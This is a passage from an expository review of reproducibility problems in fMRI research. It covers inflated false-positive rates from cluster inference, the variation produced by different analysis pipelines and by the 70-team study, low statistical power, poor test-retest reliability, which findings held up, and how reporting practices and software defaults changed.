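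*Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) used two new designs to test whether the timing of the imaginary tasks explained the false positives. Both designs had two tasks and longer rests, and one gave each person a different random order and timing. The error rates did not fall. With random timings they were, if anything, slightly higher, so shared timing can't be the main explanation.

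The researchers then mapped where the false clusters appeared. In the scans from Oulu, which were the most problematic, they found a strong signal in the superior sagittal sinus, a large vein along the top of the brain. The vein is in roughly the same place in everyone, so its fluctuations can look like a group effect. An artefact that two groups share cancels out when the groups are compared.

Several statistical remedies helped in some settings but not in all. The researchers got the permutation test to the expected error rate on all three sets of scans by first cleaning the scans with ICA FIX, a program that separates a scan into components and removes those that a trained classifier identifies as noise. For the Cambridge scans, they also had to test for both increases and decreases. For the Oulu scans, whose voxels were at least twice as large as those from the other sites, they also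 had to retrain the classifier on ten people's scans that they had labelled by hand. Cleaning alone did not correct the error rate of FSL's ordinary method, which still relied on random field theory.

### Is a resting brain a fair test?

The psychologist Scott Slotnick argued that the resting scans were unsuitable for measuring false positives. People at rest daydream and remember things, which activates a set of brain regions called the default network. This network includes the posterior cingulate, where false clusters were most common. Slotnick thought the supposed false positives might therefore be real brain activity, and that the study gave no reason to doubt published work.

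*A defense of using resting state fMRI as null data* (Nichols, Eklund and Knutsson, 2017) replied that daydreaming could produce a group result only if people's thoughts were synchronized with one another and with the imaginary task. The researchers had tried four different task timings, and the error rates were similar for a given software package and amount of smoothing. The same long-tailed correlation appears in task scans after the software has removed the task's effect, and even in scans of test objects that contain no brain.

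The researchers' best evidence came from people who had done a task. They split a uniform group of volunteers in two at random, compared the halves, which should not differ, and found the same error rates as with resting scans. Daydreaming also continues during real experiments, so the brain activity Slotnick called signal is noise to anyone studying a task, and the software has to account for it.

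Slotnick had supported his argument with an analysis of one dataset in which his own program produced no false positives. Nichols and colleagues found that the program also assumed the Gaussian curve, and they suspected that it had an edge problem similar to AFNI's. One dataset without false positives is also weak evidence, because even a method with a 30 percent error rate would produce none in most datasets.

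### High thresholds and small voxels

Flandin and Karl Friston, the creator of SPM, accepted that cluster inference fails at low thresholds but said this was no surprise, because the formula for cluster size rests on approximations that become exact only as the threshold rises. They advised researchers to keep to $p < 0.001$, SPM's usual setting, and suggested that the threshold is probably too low if a cluster has more than one peak. They repeated part of the test at 0.001, comparing two groups of ten people, and found acceptable error rates.

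They also defended formulas over permutation. When its assumptions hold, a test based on a formula is at least as good at finding real effects as a permutation test. It is also faster, gives the same answer every time, and avoids the question of which data can be shuffled, which is hard to answer in complicated designs. These are real advantages, but they matter little if the test's error rate is wrong.

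Flandin and Friston had used 3-millimetre voxels, close to the size in the original scans, whereas the 2016 study had resampled the scans to 2 millimetres. For a commentary on *Cluster failure*, Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) took resting scans of 47 people, invented a task, and resampled the same data to voxels of different sizes. The corrected p-values fell steadily as the voxels shrank, on average to less than half their original value.

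Resampling to smaller voxels adds no measurements, so it should not make a result more significant. But it lowered the software's estimate of the smoothness, $W$. In the formula for cluster size, the average volume of a noise cluster is proportional to $W^3$, so if the estimate of $W$ falls by 10 percent, the expected volume falls by about 27 percent, and an observed cluster of a given volume looks more unusual.

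This may explain part of the disagreement, but it doesn't show that the original method was sound. Two-millimetre voxels were the default in both SPM and FSL, and Friston had co-written an earlier paper that called them "more sensitive". AFNI resampled to 3 millimetres by default, and its error rates were still too high.

### How serious was the error?

Cox, Chen and colleagues (2017) called the conclusions of the 2016 paper "unnecessarily alarmist" in a letter to the journal, *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates*. The 70 percent figure was the worst result among more than 3,000 combinations of settings. They noted that, by the same standard, one could say the permutation test had an error rate of up to 40 percent. At a threshold of 0.001, and with brief events instead of long blocks, the excess of false positives was often small and would matter only for clusters that had barely passed.

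They were right about the headline figure. BrainFacts' *Are fMRI data analysis methods reliable* also describes rates of 10 to 20 percent as more typical for common tests of a single group. But even 15 percent is three times the promised 5 percent, and Cox and colleagues treated the problem as real. They added a permutation test to AFNI, and in their own simulations its error rates were all within the expected range. They doubted that researchers could extend permutation to very complicated designs. The 2018 paper replied that permutation works for virtually any regression model with independent errors.

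Kessler, Angstadt and Sripada proposed judging clusters by the false discovery rate instead of the familywise error rate. The 2018 paper lists their work among the studies that reproduced and extended its results. Every discovery in resting scans is false, as in the salmon, so the two error rates are the same and the scans can't show the benefit of the proposal.

The flaw went undetected partly because nobody had enough scans to look for it. Researchers at Stanford noted that the field took more than twenty years to discover it, and could do so only because of large public collections of data.

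### From 40,000 papers to 2,500

The press reported something much worse than an inflated error rate. *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (Neuroskeptic, 2016) collected the headlines, including *Wired*'s "Bug in fMRI software calls 15 years of research into question". That headline combined two separate findings. The 15 years referred to the AFNI bug, which had a small effect and was in only one package.

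The paper itself had encouraged the alarm with a sentence stating that its results "question the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies". That was roughly the number of fMRI papers ever published. On the NISOx blog, in *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Nichols wrote that he regretted the number, and estimated how many papers the problem really affected. He started from the 40,000 and multiplied by four proportions taken from earlier surveys:

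- 80 percent of the papers contained original data.
- 59 percent of those had corrected for multiple comparisons.
- 79 percent of the corrected studies had used cluster inference.
- 24 percent of those had used a threshold of 0.01 or weaker.

That leaves about 3,600 papers. The journal at first declined to publish a correction because the error was one of interpretation, not fact, but it later agreed. The corrected sentence refers to "a number of fMRI studies" and to "weakly significant" results. In a new estimate in 2018, Eklund and colleagues put the number of fMRI studies that had combined the 0.01 threshold with a formula-based test at about 2,500 of 23,000, or just over a tenth.

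Whether a paper was affected depended a good deal on its software. FSL's default threshold was 0.01, and SPM's was 0.001. In the survey Nichols used, 44 of 68 FSL studies had a threshold of exactly 0.01, compared with 20 of 298 SPM studies. Many researchers probably kept their software's default.

In the same calculation, Nichols estimated that a larger group of doubtful papers, about 13,000, had used no correction for multiple comparisons. Some had tested only a few regions, but he thought nearly all of the 13,000 needed a correction. The 2016 paper's finding about inflated corrections did not apply to this group.

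An affected paper isn't necessarily wrong. Eklund and colleagues described four possibilities for any one finding:

| State | What is true of the effect |
|---|---|
| Robust true positive | It is real, and it stays significant with better methods |
| Fragile true positive | It is real, but it loses significance with better methods |
| False positive | It does not exist |
| Idiosyncratic false positive | It does not exist in the population studied, but later studies find it in others |

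Nobody can be certain whether a given finding is a false positive, and few laboratories had archived their data in a form that allowed reanalysis. Eklund and colleagues advised readers to be most sceptical of uncorrected results and of barely significant clusters found with the 0.01 threshold. They thought that large clusters with p-values far below 0.05 might well survive reanalysis.

Another result in the same paper suggests some caution even at the 0.001 threshold. In 18,000 analyses of resting scans, false clusters reached the 1 percent level 69 percent as often as the 5 percent level, when they should have reached it only 20 percent as often. A corrected p-value of 0.01 was therefore much less reassuring than it looked, although these were tests of single groups, and artefacts such as the vein signal probably contributed.

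### The real effects that cluster tests miss

Noble, Scheinost and Constable (2020), in *Cluster failure or power failure?*, asked instead how many real effects cluster inference finds when it works as intended. They used data from the Human Connectome Project, a large public study in which 480 to 493 people had done each of five tasks. They treated the effects found in the full group as real, drew smaller samples from the same people, and checked how often a permutation-based cluster test found them.

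The test found fewer than 20 percent of medium-sized effects, where the average response is half the standard deviation between people. (In the finger-tapping example, a rise of 0.3 percent with a standard deviation of 0.4 gives a ratio of 0.75.) Without any correction, it found about three times as many in the same samples. The test was also more likely to find an effect in some parts of the brain than in others, even when the effects were equally strong.

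A method called threshold-free cluster enhancement roughly doubled the share of effects found. It combines evidence from many thresholds, so the researcher doesn't have to choose one. But it favoured some parts of the brain even more strongly than the ordinary cluster test did.

Noble and other colleagues later studied connections between regions instead of activity within them. In *Improving power in functional magnetic resonance imaging by moving beyond cluster-level inference*, they compared tests of single connections, clusters, and whole networks. With 40 people, the first two had about half the power of the network tests. For a medium effect in a network, tests that controlled the false discovery rate had about the same power with 40 people as tests with a familywise correction had with 80.

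They argue that low power is now the more serious problem, and that researchers can tolerate more false positives. In the connection study, fewer than 1 percent of the detected effects were false. However, they counted an effect as false only if it pointed in the wrong direction, because the full dataset suggested that a task changes nearly every connection at least slightly. If that is true, saying that a particular connection changes would almost always be true, and it is more useful to ask in which direction it changes and by how much.

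This argument is persuasive when researchers compare a demanding task with rest, because the task changes activity across much of the brain. It is weaker when they compare two similar tasks, or patients with healthy controls, because most of the brain may show no meaningful difference. In those studies, a lenient test can still produce a map that is mostly noise.

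## Would another team analysing the same scans reach the same result?

A laboratory that corrects for multiple comparisons, measures its effects on fresh data and uses a well-calibrated cluster test still has many decisions to make, such as how heavily to smooth the scans and which cutoff to use when filtering out slow drifts. The number of possible analyses is the product of the number of options at each step, so ten steps with two options each give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ analyses.

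Many of these decisions have no single right answer. For example, realigning the images leaves some noise from head movement, so researchers often add 6, 12 or 24 predictors based on the measured movements to the regression. More predictors remove more noise, but they also remove part of the task's effect if a volunteer tends to move when the task calls for a response.

Smoothing has a large effect too. According to *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging*, if a laboratory smooths 3-millimetre voxels with a 6-millimetre kernel, more than 90 percent of each voxel's new value comes from its neighbours.

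### One dataset and 6,912 analyses

Carp (2012), in *On the Plurality of (Methodological) Worlds*, measured how much such choices matter. Carp had earlier surveyed 241 published fMRI studies and found 207 different combinations of design and analysis steps. For the new experiment, Carp used existing scans of 13 people who had to respond quickly to a cue unless they received a signal to stop, and compared brain activity during successful stops with activity during ordinary responses.

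Carp chose ten analysis steps and published options for each. Six steps had two options, three steps had three, and one step had four, which makes $2^6 \times 3^3 \times 4 = 6{,}912$ pipelines, or complete sequences of analysis steps. Applying each of five corrections for multiple comparisons to every result gave 34,560 maps.

The location of the strongest activity varied widely across the pipelines. The peak voxel fell in 672 different places in the left hemisphere and 534 in the right, spread over 69 of the 128 regions in a standard atlas. In the left hemisphere, its front-to-back position had a standard deviation of 38.5 millimetres. The right inferior frontal gyrus, one part of the frontal lobe, alone contained 223 different peaks.

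The share of the brain that was significant ranged from 0 to 26.3 percent. Much of this depended on the correction. Cluster inference with a threshold of 0.01 made 12.8 percent of the brain significant in the median pipeline, and a single-voxel correction based on random field theory made 0.16 percent significant, although both promised a familywise error rate of 5 percent. (Eklund and colleagues later showed that cluster corrections at this threshold often break that promise.)

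About 90 percent of brain voxels were significant in at least one map, and no voxel was significant in all of them. A determined researcher could therefore have found activity almost anywhere, or made it disappear. But some results were stable. A spot in the right temporal lobe was significant in 93 percent of the maps, and one in the right inferior frontal gyrus, which earlier work had linked to stopping an action, was significant in 77 percent. The original study's main conclusion mostly held up, but the strength and exact position of the activity remained uncertain.

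The extremes probably overstate how far careful analysts would disagree. Carp counted every combination equally, including those that skipped the filter for slow drifts or ignored the correlation of noise over time. But Carp also tried only a few options per step and ran nearly everything in SPM, which may understate the disagreement.

Flexible methods produce extra false positives only if researchers report their results selectively. Carp knew of no direct evidence that fMRI researchers did this, but pointed out that it can happen without intent to mislead. A researcher whose result disagrees with earlier studies may keep adjusting the analysis settings until the result looks "correct", and then stop.

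### Seventy teams and nine questions

Carp used a computer to generate his pipelines by combining every option with every other. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) tested what researchers do when they make the choices themselves. They gave 70 teams the scans of 108 people who had accepted or rejected a series of gambles, each with a possible gain and a possible loss. All but one of the teams had published fMRI research before.

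The teams had up to 100 days to test nine hypotheses, each predicting how activity in a particular region would relate to the gains or losses. They were to analyse the scans as they normally would, correct for multiple comparisons across the whole brain, and answer yes or no to each hypothesis. They also submitted their maps, with and without a threshold.

No two teams used the same pipeline. Their answers were as follows:

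| Hypotheses | Teams that answered yes |
|---|---|
| Number 5 | 84% |
| Numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 | 21% to 37% |
| Numbers 7, 8 and 9 | 6% each |

On average, 20 percent of the teams disagreed with the majority, compared with close to 50 percent if they had answered at random. Most teams agreed on four of the nine hypotheses, but on the other five an average of about 29 percent disagreed with the majority. Russell Poldrack, who helped lead the project, told Stanford News (2020) that the main worry was that teams with identical data and hypotheses "came to very different conclusions".

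As Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues point out, the teams had no incentive to find an effect, so the disagreement reflects ordinary practice more than a search for positive results. A laboratory that wanted a positive result could have chosen an analysis that produced one, because at least four teams answered yes to each hypothesis, including the three that nearly every team rejected.

The gambling task was fairly complicated, and researchers could model it in several ways. A simpler task, such as finger tapping, might have produced less disagreement.

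### Why similar maps gave different answers

Before thresholding, the teams' maps agreed much better than their yes-or-no answers. For each hypothesis, a large group of teams had similar maps, with average correlations of 0.44 to 0.85 within the group. Yet for hypothesis 1, 38 percent of the teams in this group answered yes and the rest no.

After thresholding, little of the agreement remained. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median overlap between two teams' active voxels ranged from 0.00 to 0.06 across the hypotheses. For every hypothesis, some teams found no active voxels and others found tens of thousands.

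A cutoff can do this because a correlation doesn't depend on the overall size of the numbers. Suppose the second team's t-statistics are 30 percent higher than the first team's at every voxel. The two maps have a correlation of exactly 1. But with a cutoff of 3.73, a voxel with a $t$ of 3.2 for the first team and 4.16 for the second is active only in the second team's map.

Teams with smoother maps were more likely to answer yes, and this was the strongest predictor that Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues found. Smoothness ranged from 2.5 to 21 millimetres, although no team had deliberately smoothed by more than 9. The remaining smoothness came from other parts of the analysis, such as how the team dealt with head movement. Teams also seemed to answer yes more often if they used FSL, or if they used a correction based on a formula instead of a permutation test, but the evidence for both was weaker.

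The teams also had to decide where each region begins and ends. One of the regions, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, has no agreed boundary, so two teams could see the same coloured patch and disagree about whether it is in that region.

To test these explanations, the researchers applied one threshold and one set of region boundaries to all the unthresholded maps. The amount of disagreement stayed about the same. Much of it must therefore have come from earlier steps, which had changed the strength of the effects without much changing their overall pattern.

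Some teams had made mistakes. For hypotheses 1 and 3, seven teams had maps that showed the opposite pattern to the main group's. Four of those teams had failed to separate the effect of a larger gain from the effect of doing the task at all.

*The Failure of Blobology* (2022) argues that asking teams for a yes or no answer caused some of the disagreement. That seems right. When the researchers combined the teams' unthresholded maps in a meta-analysis, they found evidence for hypotheses 2, 4, 5 and 6, although most teams had answered no to three of these. Counting the yes and no answers would have missed effects that were present in many of the maps but fell below the cutoff.

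Nobody knows which of the nine hypotheses are true, so we can't assume the pooled result is correct. All the maps also came from the same 108 people, so pooling them can't remove errors caused by who happened to volunteer.

### What researchers expected

Before releasing the results, the project ran two prediction markets in which researchers traded on the share of teams that had answered yes to each hypothesis. The final price was the market's forecast. One market had 83 active traders from the analysis teams, and the other had 65 from outside those teams.

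Both groups expected far more positive answers than there were. Team members forecast 60 percent on average and outsiders 69 percent, while the true average was about 28 percent. Team members did rank the hypotheses almost perfectly from least to most supported, perhaps because they had seen the data. Traders who rated themselves as experts in neuroimaging did no better than the others.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

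More recently, researchers have concentrated on how to measure and handle the variation between pipelines, and they still use the 70-team study as a reference point. *HCP Multi-Pipeline* (2025) describes a public dataset built for this purpose, which contains maps of 1,080 people from 24 pipelines, made from Human Connectome Project scans. Germani, Rolland and colleagues (2025) used the dataset in *On the validity of fMRI mega-analyses using data processed with different pipelines* to study a risk of sharing processed maps. If a researcher compares two groups whose maps came from different pipelines, the difference between the pipelines can look like a difference between the groups.

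*Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* (2025) develops ways to combine the results of a multiverse analysis, in which the same data are analysed in several ways, and tries them on maps from 55 of the 70 teams. An ordinary meta-analysis would wrongly treat these results as separate evidence. The new methods assume that every pipeline is valid, so researchers first need to find errors like those of the four teams. *The Comet Toolbox* (2026) presents software for multiverse analyses of brain networks and demonstrates it with 192 pipelines.

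A newer many-team study of a related method found somewhat better agreement. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) also tracks blood oxygen, but does so by shining light through the scalp. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* (2025) reports that, across 38 submissions, at least 80 percent of the teams agreed on five of seven group-level hypotheses. In the fMRI study, agreement reached that level on four of nine. The two studies used different tasks and questions, so this doesn't show that fNIRS is more dependable.

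### Small studies overstate their effects

Even if every team used the same pipeline, a small study would often miss a real effect. In *Power failure*, Button, Ioannidis and colleagues (2013) calculated the power of 730 neuroscience studies, meaning each study's chance of detecting a real effect. They treated the pooled effect in each of 49 meta-analyses as the true one, and found a median power of 21 percent. For neuroimaging, *Opportunities for increased reproducibility and replicability of developmental neuroimaging* quotes their estimate of 8 percent, which came from studies of brain volume, not brain activity.

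Yarkoni had shown that small samples exaggerate the correlations that reach significance, and the same happens with a simple average. Suppose finger tapping raises the signal in one region by 0.1 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percent between people. Each laboratory that tests this region calls its result significant if its average is at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. With 16 people, the standard error is $0.4/\sqrt{16} = 0.1$ percent, so a laboratory has to observe a rise of about 0.2 percent, twice the true average, for its result to count as significant. A laboratory that measured the true average exactly would report no significant effect.

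| People in each study | Smallest significant rise | Power | Average significant rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.20% | 17% | 0.25% |
| 64 | 0.10% | 52% | 0.14% |
| 256 | 0.05% | 98% | 0.10% |

If journals publish only the significant results, readers of the 16-person studies will think the effect is two and a half times its true size.

Low power also makes a significant result less likely to be true. *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* simulates t-tests with a power of 0.78 for 16 observations per group and 0.22 for 4 per group. Suppose researchers test 1,000 effects, of which 100 are real, at the usual 0.05 level. They will get about 45 false positives at either sample size. With 16 observations per group, they will also find 78 real effects, so 37 percent of their discoveries will be false. With 4 per group, they will find only 22 real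 effects, which raises the share of false discoveries to 67 percent.

Nord, Valton and colleagues (2017), in *Power-up*, reanalysed Button and colleagues' data and objected to summarizing it with one number. The 730 studies fell into several distinct groups, and power varied widely between subfields. It was especially low in studies linking single genes to traits, and in meta-analyses that had found no effect. This correction matters because any study, however large, will seem to have low power if the effect it looks for doesn't exist. But the reanalysis doesn't show that the typical imaging study was large enough.

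*Empirical assessment of published effect sizes and power* (Szucs and Ioannidis, 2017) found a similar problem in a much larger survey, covering 26,841 statistical results from 3,801 papers in psychology and cognitive neuroscience. The median effect was 0.93 standard deviations among significant results and 0.24 among nonsignificant ones. Part of this gap reflects real differences in effect size, since large effects reach significance more easily. According to a *Correction* (2021), median power to detect a medium-sized effect was 0.46, and it was lower in cognitive neuroscience than in psychology.

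### The same person, scanned twice

More volunteers reduce the error in a group average, but they don't make each person's measurement more reliable. Elliott, Knodt and colleagues (2020), in *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?*, tested the reliability of fMRI by comparing repeated scans of the same people. They used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is roughly

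$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between people}}{\text{variance between people} + \text{error variance}}$$

Their meta-analysis covered 90 experiments with about a thousand people. In 77 of them, researchers reported every ICC they had calculated, and the average was 0.40. In the other 13, they reported only values above some minimum, and the average was 0.71. The same kind of selection that had inflated the correlations with personality had thus also exaggerated the reliability of fMRI.

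Many of these experiments were old or small, so Elliott and colleagues also analysed recent scans of 65 people, each scanned twice, two to five months apart on average. All 11 tasks strongly activated their target regions in the group as a whole, but the ICCs in those regions ranged from 0.07 to 0.49. Measures of brain anatomy from the same people, such as the average thickness of the cortex, had ICCs above 0.9, so the scanner itself did not cause the low ICCs.

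A task can reveal a group effect reliably but measure individual differences poorly, because researchers design it to activate everyone's brain in the same way. Suppose tapping raises the signal by 0.3 percent on average, with standard deviations of 0.1 for lasting differences between people and 0.15 for noise in each person's measurement. With sixteen people, the group $t$ would be about 6.7, which is very strong evidence of an effect. Yet the ICC would be only $0.1^2/(0.1^2 + 0.15^2) \approx 0.31$, so the scans would be a poor guide to who responds most.

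Vul and colleagues assumed that fMRI had a reliability of 0.7 when they calculated the highest correlation researchers should expect. If the reliability is 0.4 instead, that maximum falls from about 0.75 to 0.57. Elliott and colleagues calculated that detecting a true correlation of 0.3 would require more than 214 people, but the median sample size in fMRI studies was 28.5.

A reply, *fMRI can be highly reliable, but it depends on what you measure*, argues that this picture is too negative because it relies on small samples and on average activity in single regions. Measures that combine activity from many voxels have reached ICCs above 0.75 in eight studies of pain and in a study of more than 300 people viewing emotional images. The reply also argues that some medical uses of fMRI don't require stable differences between people.

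These are good reasons not to apply the figure of 0.40 to all of fMRI. Elliott and colleagues had themselves recommended combining voxels as one way to improve reliability. But the higher figures come from scans repeated over a short period, and they don't make the older single-region measures more reliable. Those are the measures researchers had most often compared with people's scores for anxiety, empathy and distress.

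## What survived, and did researchers change how they work?

Some of the best-known brain imaging results never depended on the faulty methods, because the effects were large enough for almost any reasonable analysis to find them. Others shrank or vanished when researchers measured them again with more people or fresh data. Researchers still dispute a few, often because they disagree about what the brain activity means.

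### Maps that appear in a single brain

Maps of the visual field are probably the most secure results in human fMRI. A volunteer stares at a fixed point while a chequered wedge sweeps around it like the hand of a clock. Each spot in the early visual cortex responds when the wedge crosses one part of the view, so the timing of the response shows which direction from the centre of gaze the spot represents. An expanding ring gives the distance from that centre. Neighbouring spots in the cortex represent neighbouring parts of the view. Researchers can map this in one person in a single session, and they get much the same map from a repeat scan.

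The maps also match much older evidence. During the First World War, the neurologist Gordon Holmes examined soldiers with wounds to the back of the head and used the position of their blind patches to work out which part of the visual cortex serves which part of the field of view. When surgeons stimulate this cortex electrically, patients see spots of light whose location depends on where the electrode is.

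The fusiform face area has similar support. In *The Fusiform Face Area* (1997), Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun scanned 15 people and, in 12 of them, found a patch that responded more to faces than to everyday objects. They then tested the patch in some of these people with new comparisons, such as faces against houses and faces against hands. They therefore used separate scans to locate the patch and to measure its response.

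Finding the same patch in one person after another is strong evidence. Suppose noise alone would produce a patch in roughly the right place in 5 percent of people. The chance of finding one in 12 of 15 people would be

$$\binom{15}{12} \times 0.05^{12} \times 0.95^{3} \approx 10^{-13}$$

This assumes that the errors in different people are independent. An artefact that everyone shares, such as the false clusters produced by the vein in the Oulu scans, could still mislead researchers, so evidence that doesn't rely on blood flow is especially valuable. Damage in and around the fusiform gyrus can leave people unable to recognise faces. When Parvizi and colleagues (2012) passed a weak current through the face area of a patient with electrodes implanted for epilepsy, he saw the face of the person in front of him change shape. Mégevand and colleagues (2014) stimulated the place region in another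 patient, who then saw scenes that weren't there, including views of his own neighbourhood.

A more detailed claim about the face area did not survive. In 2006, Grill-Spector and colleagues reported that individual voxels inside it had stable preferences for various things other than faces. In *Voodoo and circularity errors*, Vul and Pashler (2012) recount that Baker and colleagues applied the same analysis to voxels from the nasal cavity and found a similar variety of stable preferences, because the method itself produced them. According to Discover's *Voodoo Neuroscience Revisited*, Grill-Spector and colleagues quickly accepted the criticism and admitted that some of their conclusions had been wrong.

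Surgeons use fMRI to plan operations near the areas that control movement and language, and they can check a map by stimulating the exposed brain. For language, they can also compare it with the Wada test, in which doctors anaesthetise one half of the brain at a time and see whether the patient can still speak. Bauer and colleagues (2014) pooled such comparisons and found that the two methods agreed in 94 percent of patients with typical, left-sided language but in only 51 percent of those with atypical language. Surgeons therefore have more reason to doubt fMRI in atypical patients. Blood vessels near a tumour may also respond abnormally, and a region that looks inactive may still be necessary for speech.

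The default mode network is secure in a more limited sense, because researchers agree much more on its existence than on its function. Its regions show a weaker signal during most demanding tasks than at rest, and their signals rise and fall together while people lie still. Researchers can therefore find the network in two separate ways, and with enough scanning they can map it in one person. But damage to the network causes no simple deficit comparable to the trouble with faces that follows damage near the fusiform gyrus.

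### Correlations that shrank

Vul and Pashler recall a talk in early 2005 that helped start their investigation. The speaker reported that activity in one small brain region accounted for most of the variation in how fast volunteers walked out of the experiment several hours later. As far as they know, nobody published the finding. For it to be true, people's walking speeds would have to be very stable, and a single spot in the brain would have to determine them hours in advance.

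Published correlations of this size shrank when researchers measured them again on held-back scans or in larger samples, as Yarkoni's account of small studies would predict. The relationships may still exist, but the original figures overstated their strength.

In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (2022), Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues used scans of about 50,000 people to estimate how strongly brain structure and connectivity correlate with measures such as cognitive ability and mental health. The median correlation was 0.01, the strongest 1 percent exceeded 0.06, and the largest they could replicate was 0.16. Detecting a correlation of 0.06 with 80 percent power requires about 2,200 people, and detecting one of 0.16 requires about 300, before correcting for multiple tests. In *Brain-behavior correlations: Two paths toward reliability* (2022),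 Gratton, Nelson and Gordon replied that large samples are only one solution. Researchers can also scan a few people for many hours and compare each person's brain under different conditions, which removes differences between people from the noise. This approach worked well for the visual maps. It suits questions about how a brain changes with a task, a treatment or a mood, but a study of ten people can't establish how anxious people in general differ from calm ones.

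### Social pain and the cingulate

The Cyberball study's correlation of 0.88 between cingulate activity and distress came from 13 people and a circular analysis, so it is weak evidence of how strong the relationship is. The study also claimed that rejection and physical pain share a basis in the brain, and researchers have since tested that separate claim more directly.

Kross, Berman and colleagues (2011) recruited 40 people who had recently had an unwanted break-up. In the scanner, the volunteers looked at photographs of their former partners and, on other trials, felt painful heat on the arm. The two experiences activated overlapping regions, including some that process bodily sensation. This was better evidence than the original study's because the same people felt both kinds of pain.

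However, overlapping regions can contain different patterns of activity. In *Separate neural representations for physical pain and social rejection* (2014), Woo, Koban, Kross and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 60 people and trained pattern classifiers on the results. When tested on people outside the training data, one classifier distinguished painful heat from warmth with 92 percent accuracy, and another distinguished former partners from friends with 80 percent. Neither did better than chance at the other's task. Inside the anterior cingulate, the patterns for pain and rejection were uncorrelated. Different groups of cells in the same region could produce this result, and an ordinary contrast would not separate them.

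Lieberman and Eisenberger defended the pain interpretation in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain* (2015). They searched Neurosynth, an automated database of more than 10,000 imaging studies, and argued that pain was the best single explanation for activity in the upper part of the cingulate. Wager, Atlas and colleagues, including Neurosynth's creator, Yarkoni, replied in *Pain in the ACC?* (2016) that many other tasks activate the region too. Poldrack had raised the same problem of selectivity ten years earlier with Broca's area.

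The original observation is also in some doubt. Mwilambwe-Tshilobo and Spreng (2021) pooled 53 Cyberball studies with 1,817 participants and found no reliable activity in the upper cingulate. Fewer than 15 percent of the studies had reported a peak there. Exclusion did reliably activate other regions, mostly ones associated with the default mode network. Their method pools only the locations each study published, so it could miss a weak effect that rarely passed the threshold, as Lieberman and Cunningham had warned. But such a weak effect would be very different from the one that made the original study famous.

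### How many papers still skip the correction?

After Bennett and colleagues, other researchers also counted the papers that had not corrected for multiple comparisons. Carp surveyed 241 studies published between 2007 and 2012 and found that 41 percent had not. In *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies*, Yeung (2018) compared Carp's result with two surveys of leading journals, by Guo and colleagues (2014) and by Woo, Krishnan and Wager (2014), and added a count for 2017.

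| Survey | Papers | Published | No correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bennett and colleagues | 490, from five journals | 2008 | 29% |
| Carp | 241 | 2007–2012 | 41% |
| Guo and colleagues | 100, from six leading journals | 2010–2011 | 19% |
| Woo, Krishnan and Wager | 814, from seven leading journals | 2010–2011 | 6% |
| Yeung | 388, from 125 journals | 2017 | 4% |

The surveys' figures differ widely even for the same years, so the choice of journals and the definition of a correction must matter a lot. We therefore can't read the column as a trend. The fairest comparison is between Carp's survey and the one from 2017, because Yeung followed Carp's search method and also included many less prominent journals. The fall from 41 to 4 percent is probably too large to come only from differences in sampling.

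Yeung nevertheless concluded that statistical practice had not changed since the early 2010s. That conclusion doesn't fit the figures on correction well, but it fits those on sample size and cluster thresholds better. The median study had 33 people, close to the 28.5 an earlier analysis found for 2015, and more than a third of the studies had 25 or fewer. Cluster thresholds had also changed only slightly. Of the 270 studies that used cluster inference, 53 percent used a threshold more lenient than 0.001 or didn't report one, compared with about 61 percent in the survey by Woo, Krishnan and Wager.

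Thresholds varied widely with the software used. About 71 percent of the SPM studies used a threshold of 0.001 or stricter, compared with 38 percent for AFNI and 23 percent for FSL. The FSL share was about 20 percent in the earlier survey. Only six of the 270 studies used a permutation test to judge their clusters.

*Cluster failure* came out in the summer of 2016, and Yeung collected the articles in July 2017. Many of the researchers must have analysed their data, and some must have submitted their articles, before they could have read it. These numbers are therefore too early to show whether researchers ignored the paper.

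More recent evidence is patchier. Yeung's 2024 study shows that researchers still used uncorrected cutoffs in the 2020s. It doesn't show how common this was, because it covered only articles citing Lieberman and Cunningham, a paper known for its lenient threshold. A review of stroke recovery, *Neuroplasticity in Post-Stroke Aphasia*, reports that most whole-brain analyses in that field lacked an appropriate correction. The reviewers applied a stricter standard than Carp did, counting a lenient cluster threshold as a moderate flaw and an arbitrary minimum cluster size as a major one.

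### Guidelines and defaults

The field had published guidelines before the 2009 controversy. In 2008, Poldrack and colleagues asked researchers to report how many voxels they had tested and how they had corrected for multiple comparisons. Researchers who limited the correction to a small region had to choose that region independently of the effect they were testing, which rules out one form of circular analysis. The guidelines also warned against the "imager's fallacy", which is concluding that two groups differ because an effect is significant in one but not the other, without comparing the groups directly.

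These guidelines were voluntary and covered only what to report. Many papers in Carp's survey left out basic details of their methods. Carp told the British Psychological Society that the omissions were unlikely to be dishonest, because researchers were following the norms of their field. Carp also called for standard reporting rules like those for clinical trials.

By 2016 some journals had started to set their own standards, which differed over the same question that had divided Lieberman and Bennett's group. *NeuroImage: Clinical* asked for a strict cluster-defining threshold, such as 0.001, unless researchers used a permutation test, and it encouraged them to register their analysis plans in advance. The editors of *Biological Psychiatry: Cognitive Neuroscience and Neuroimaging* recommended a strict threshold for studies of very small brain regions, but they were willing to accept a weaker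 one where exact location mattered less, because studies with fewer than 50 people per group often miss real effects. They also suggested testing a few regions instead of the whole brain.

Changing the software may have done more than asking researchers to change their habits. FSL's default cluster-defining threshold later rose from a z-score of 2.3 to 3.1, or roughly from p = 0.01 to p = 0.001. According to Eklund and colleagues, all three major packages also supported permutation tests by 2018. A researcher who never reads a statistics paper will now usually get a better analysis than a similar researcher would have in 2010.

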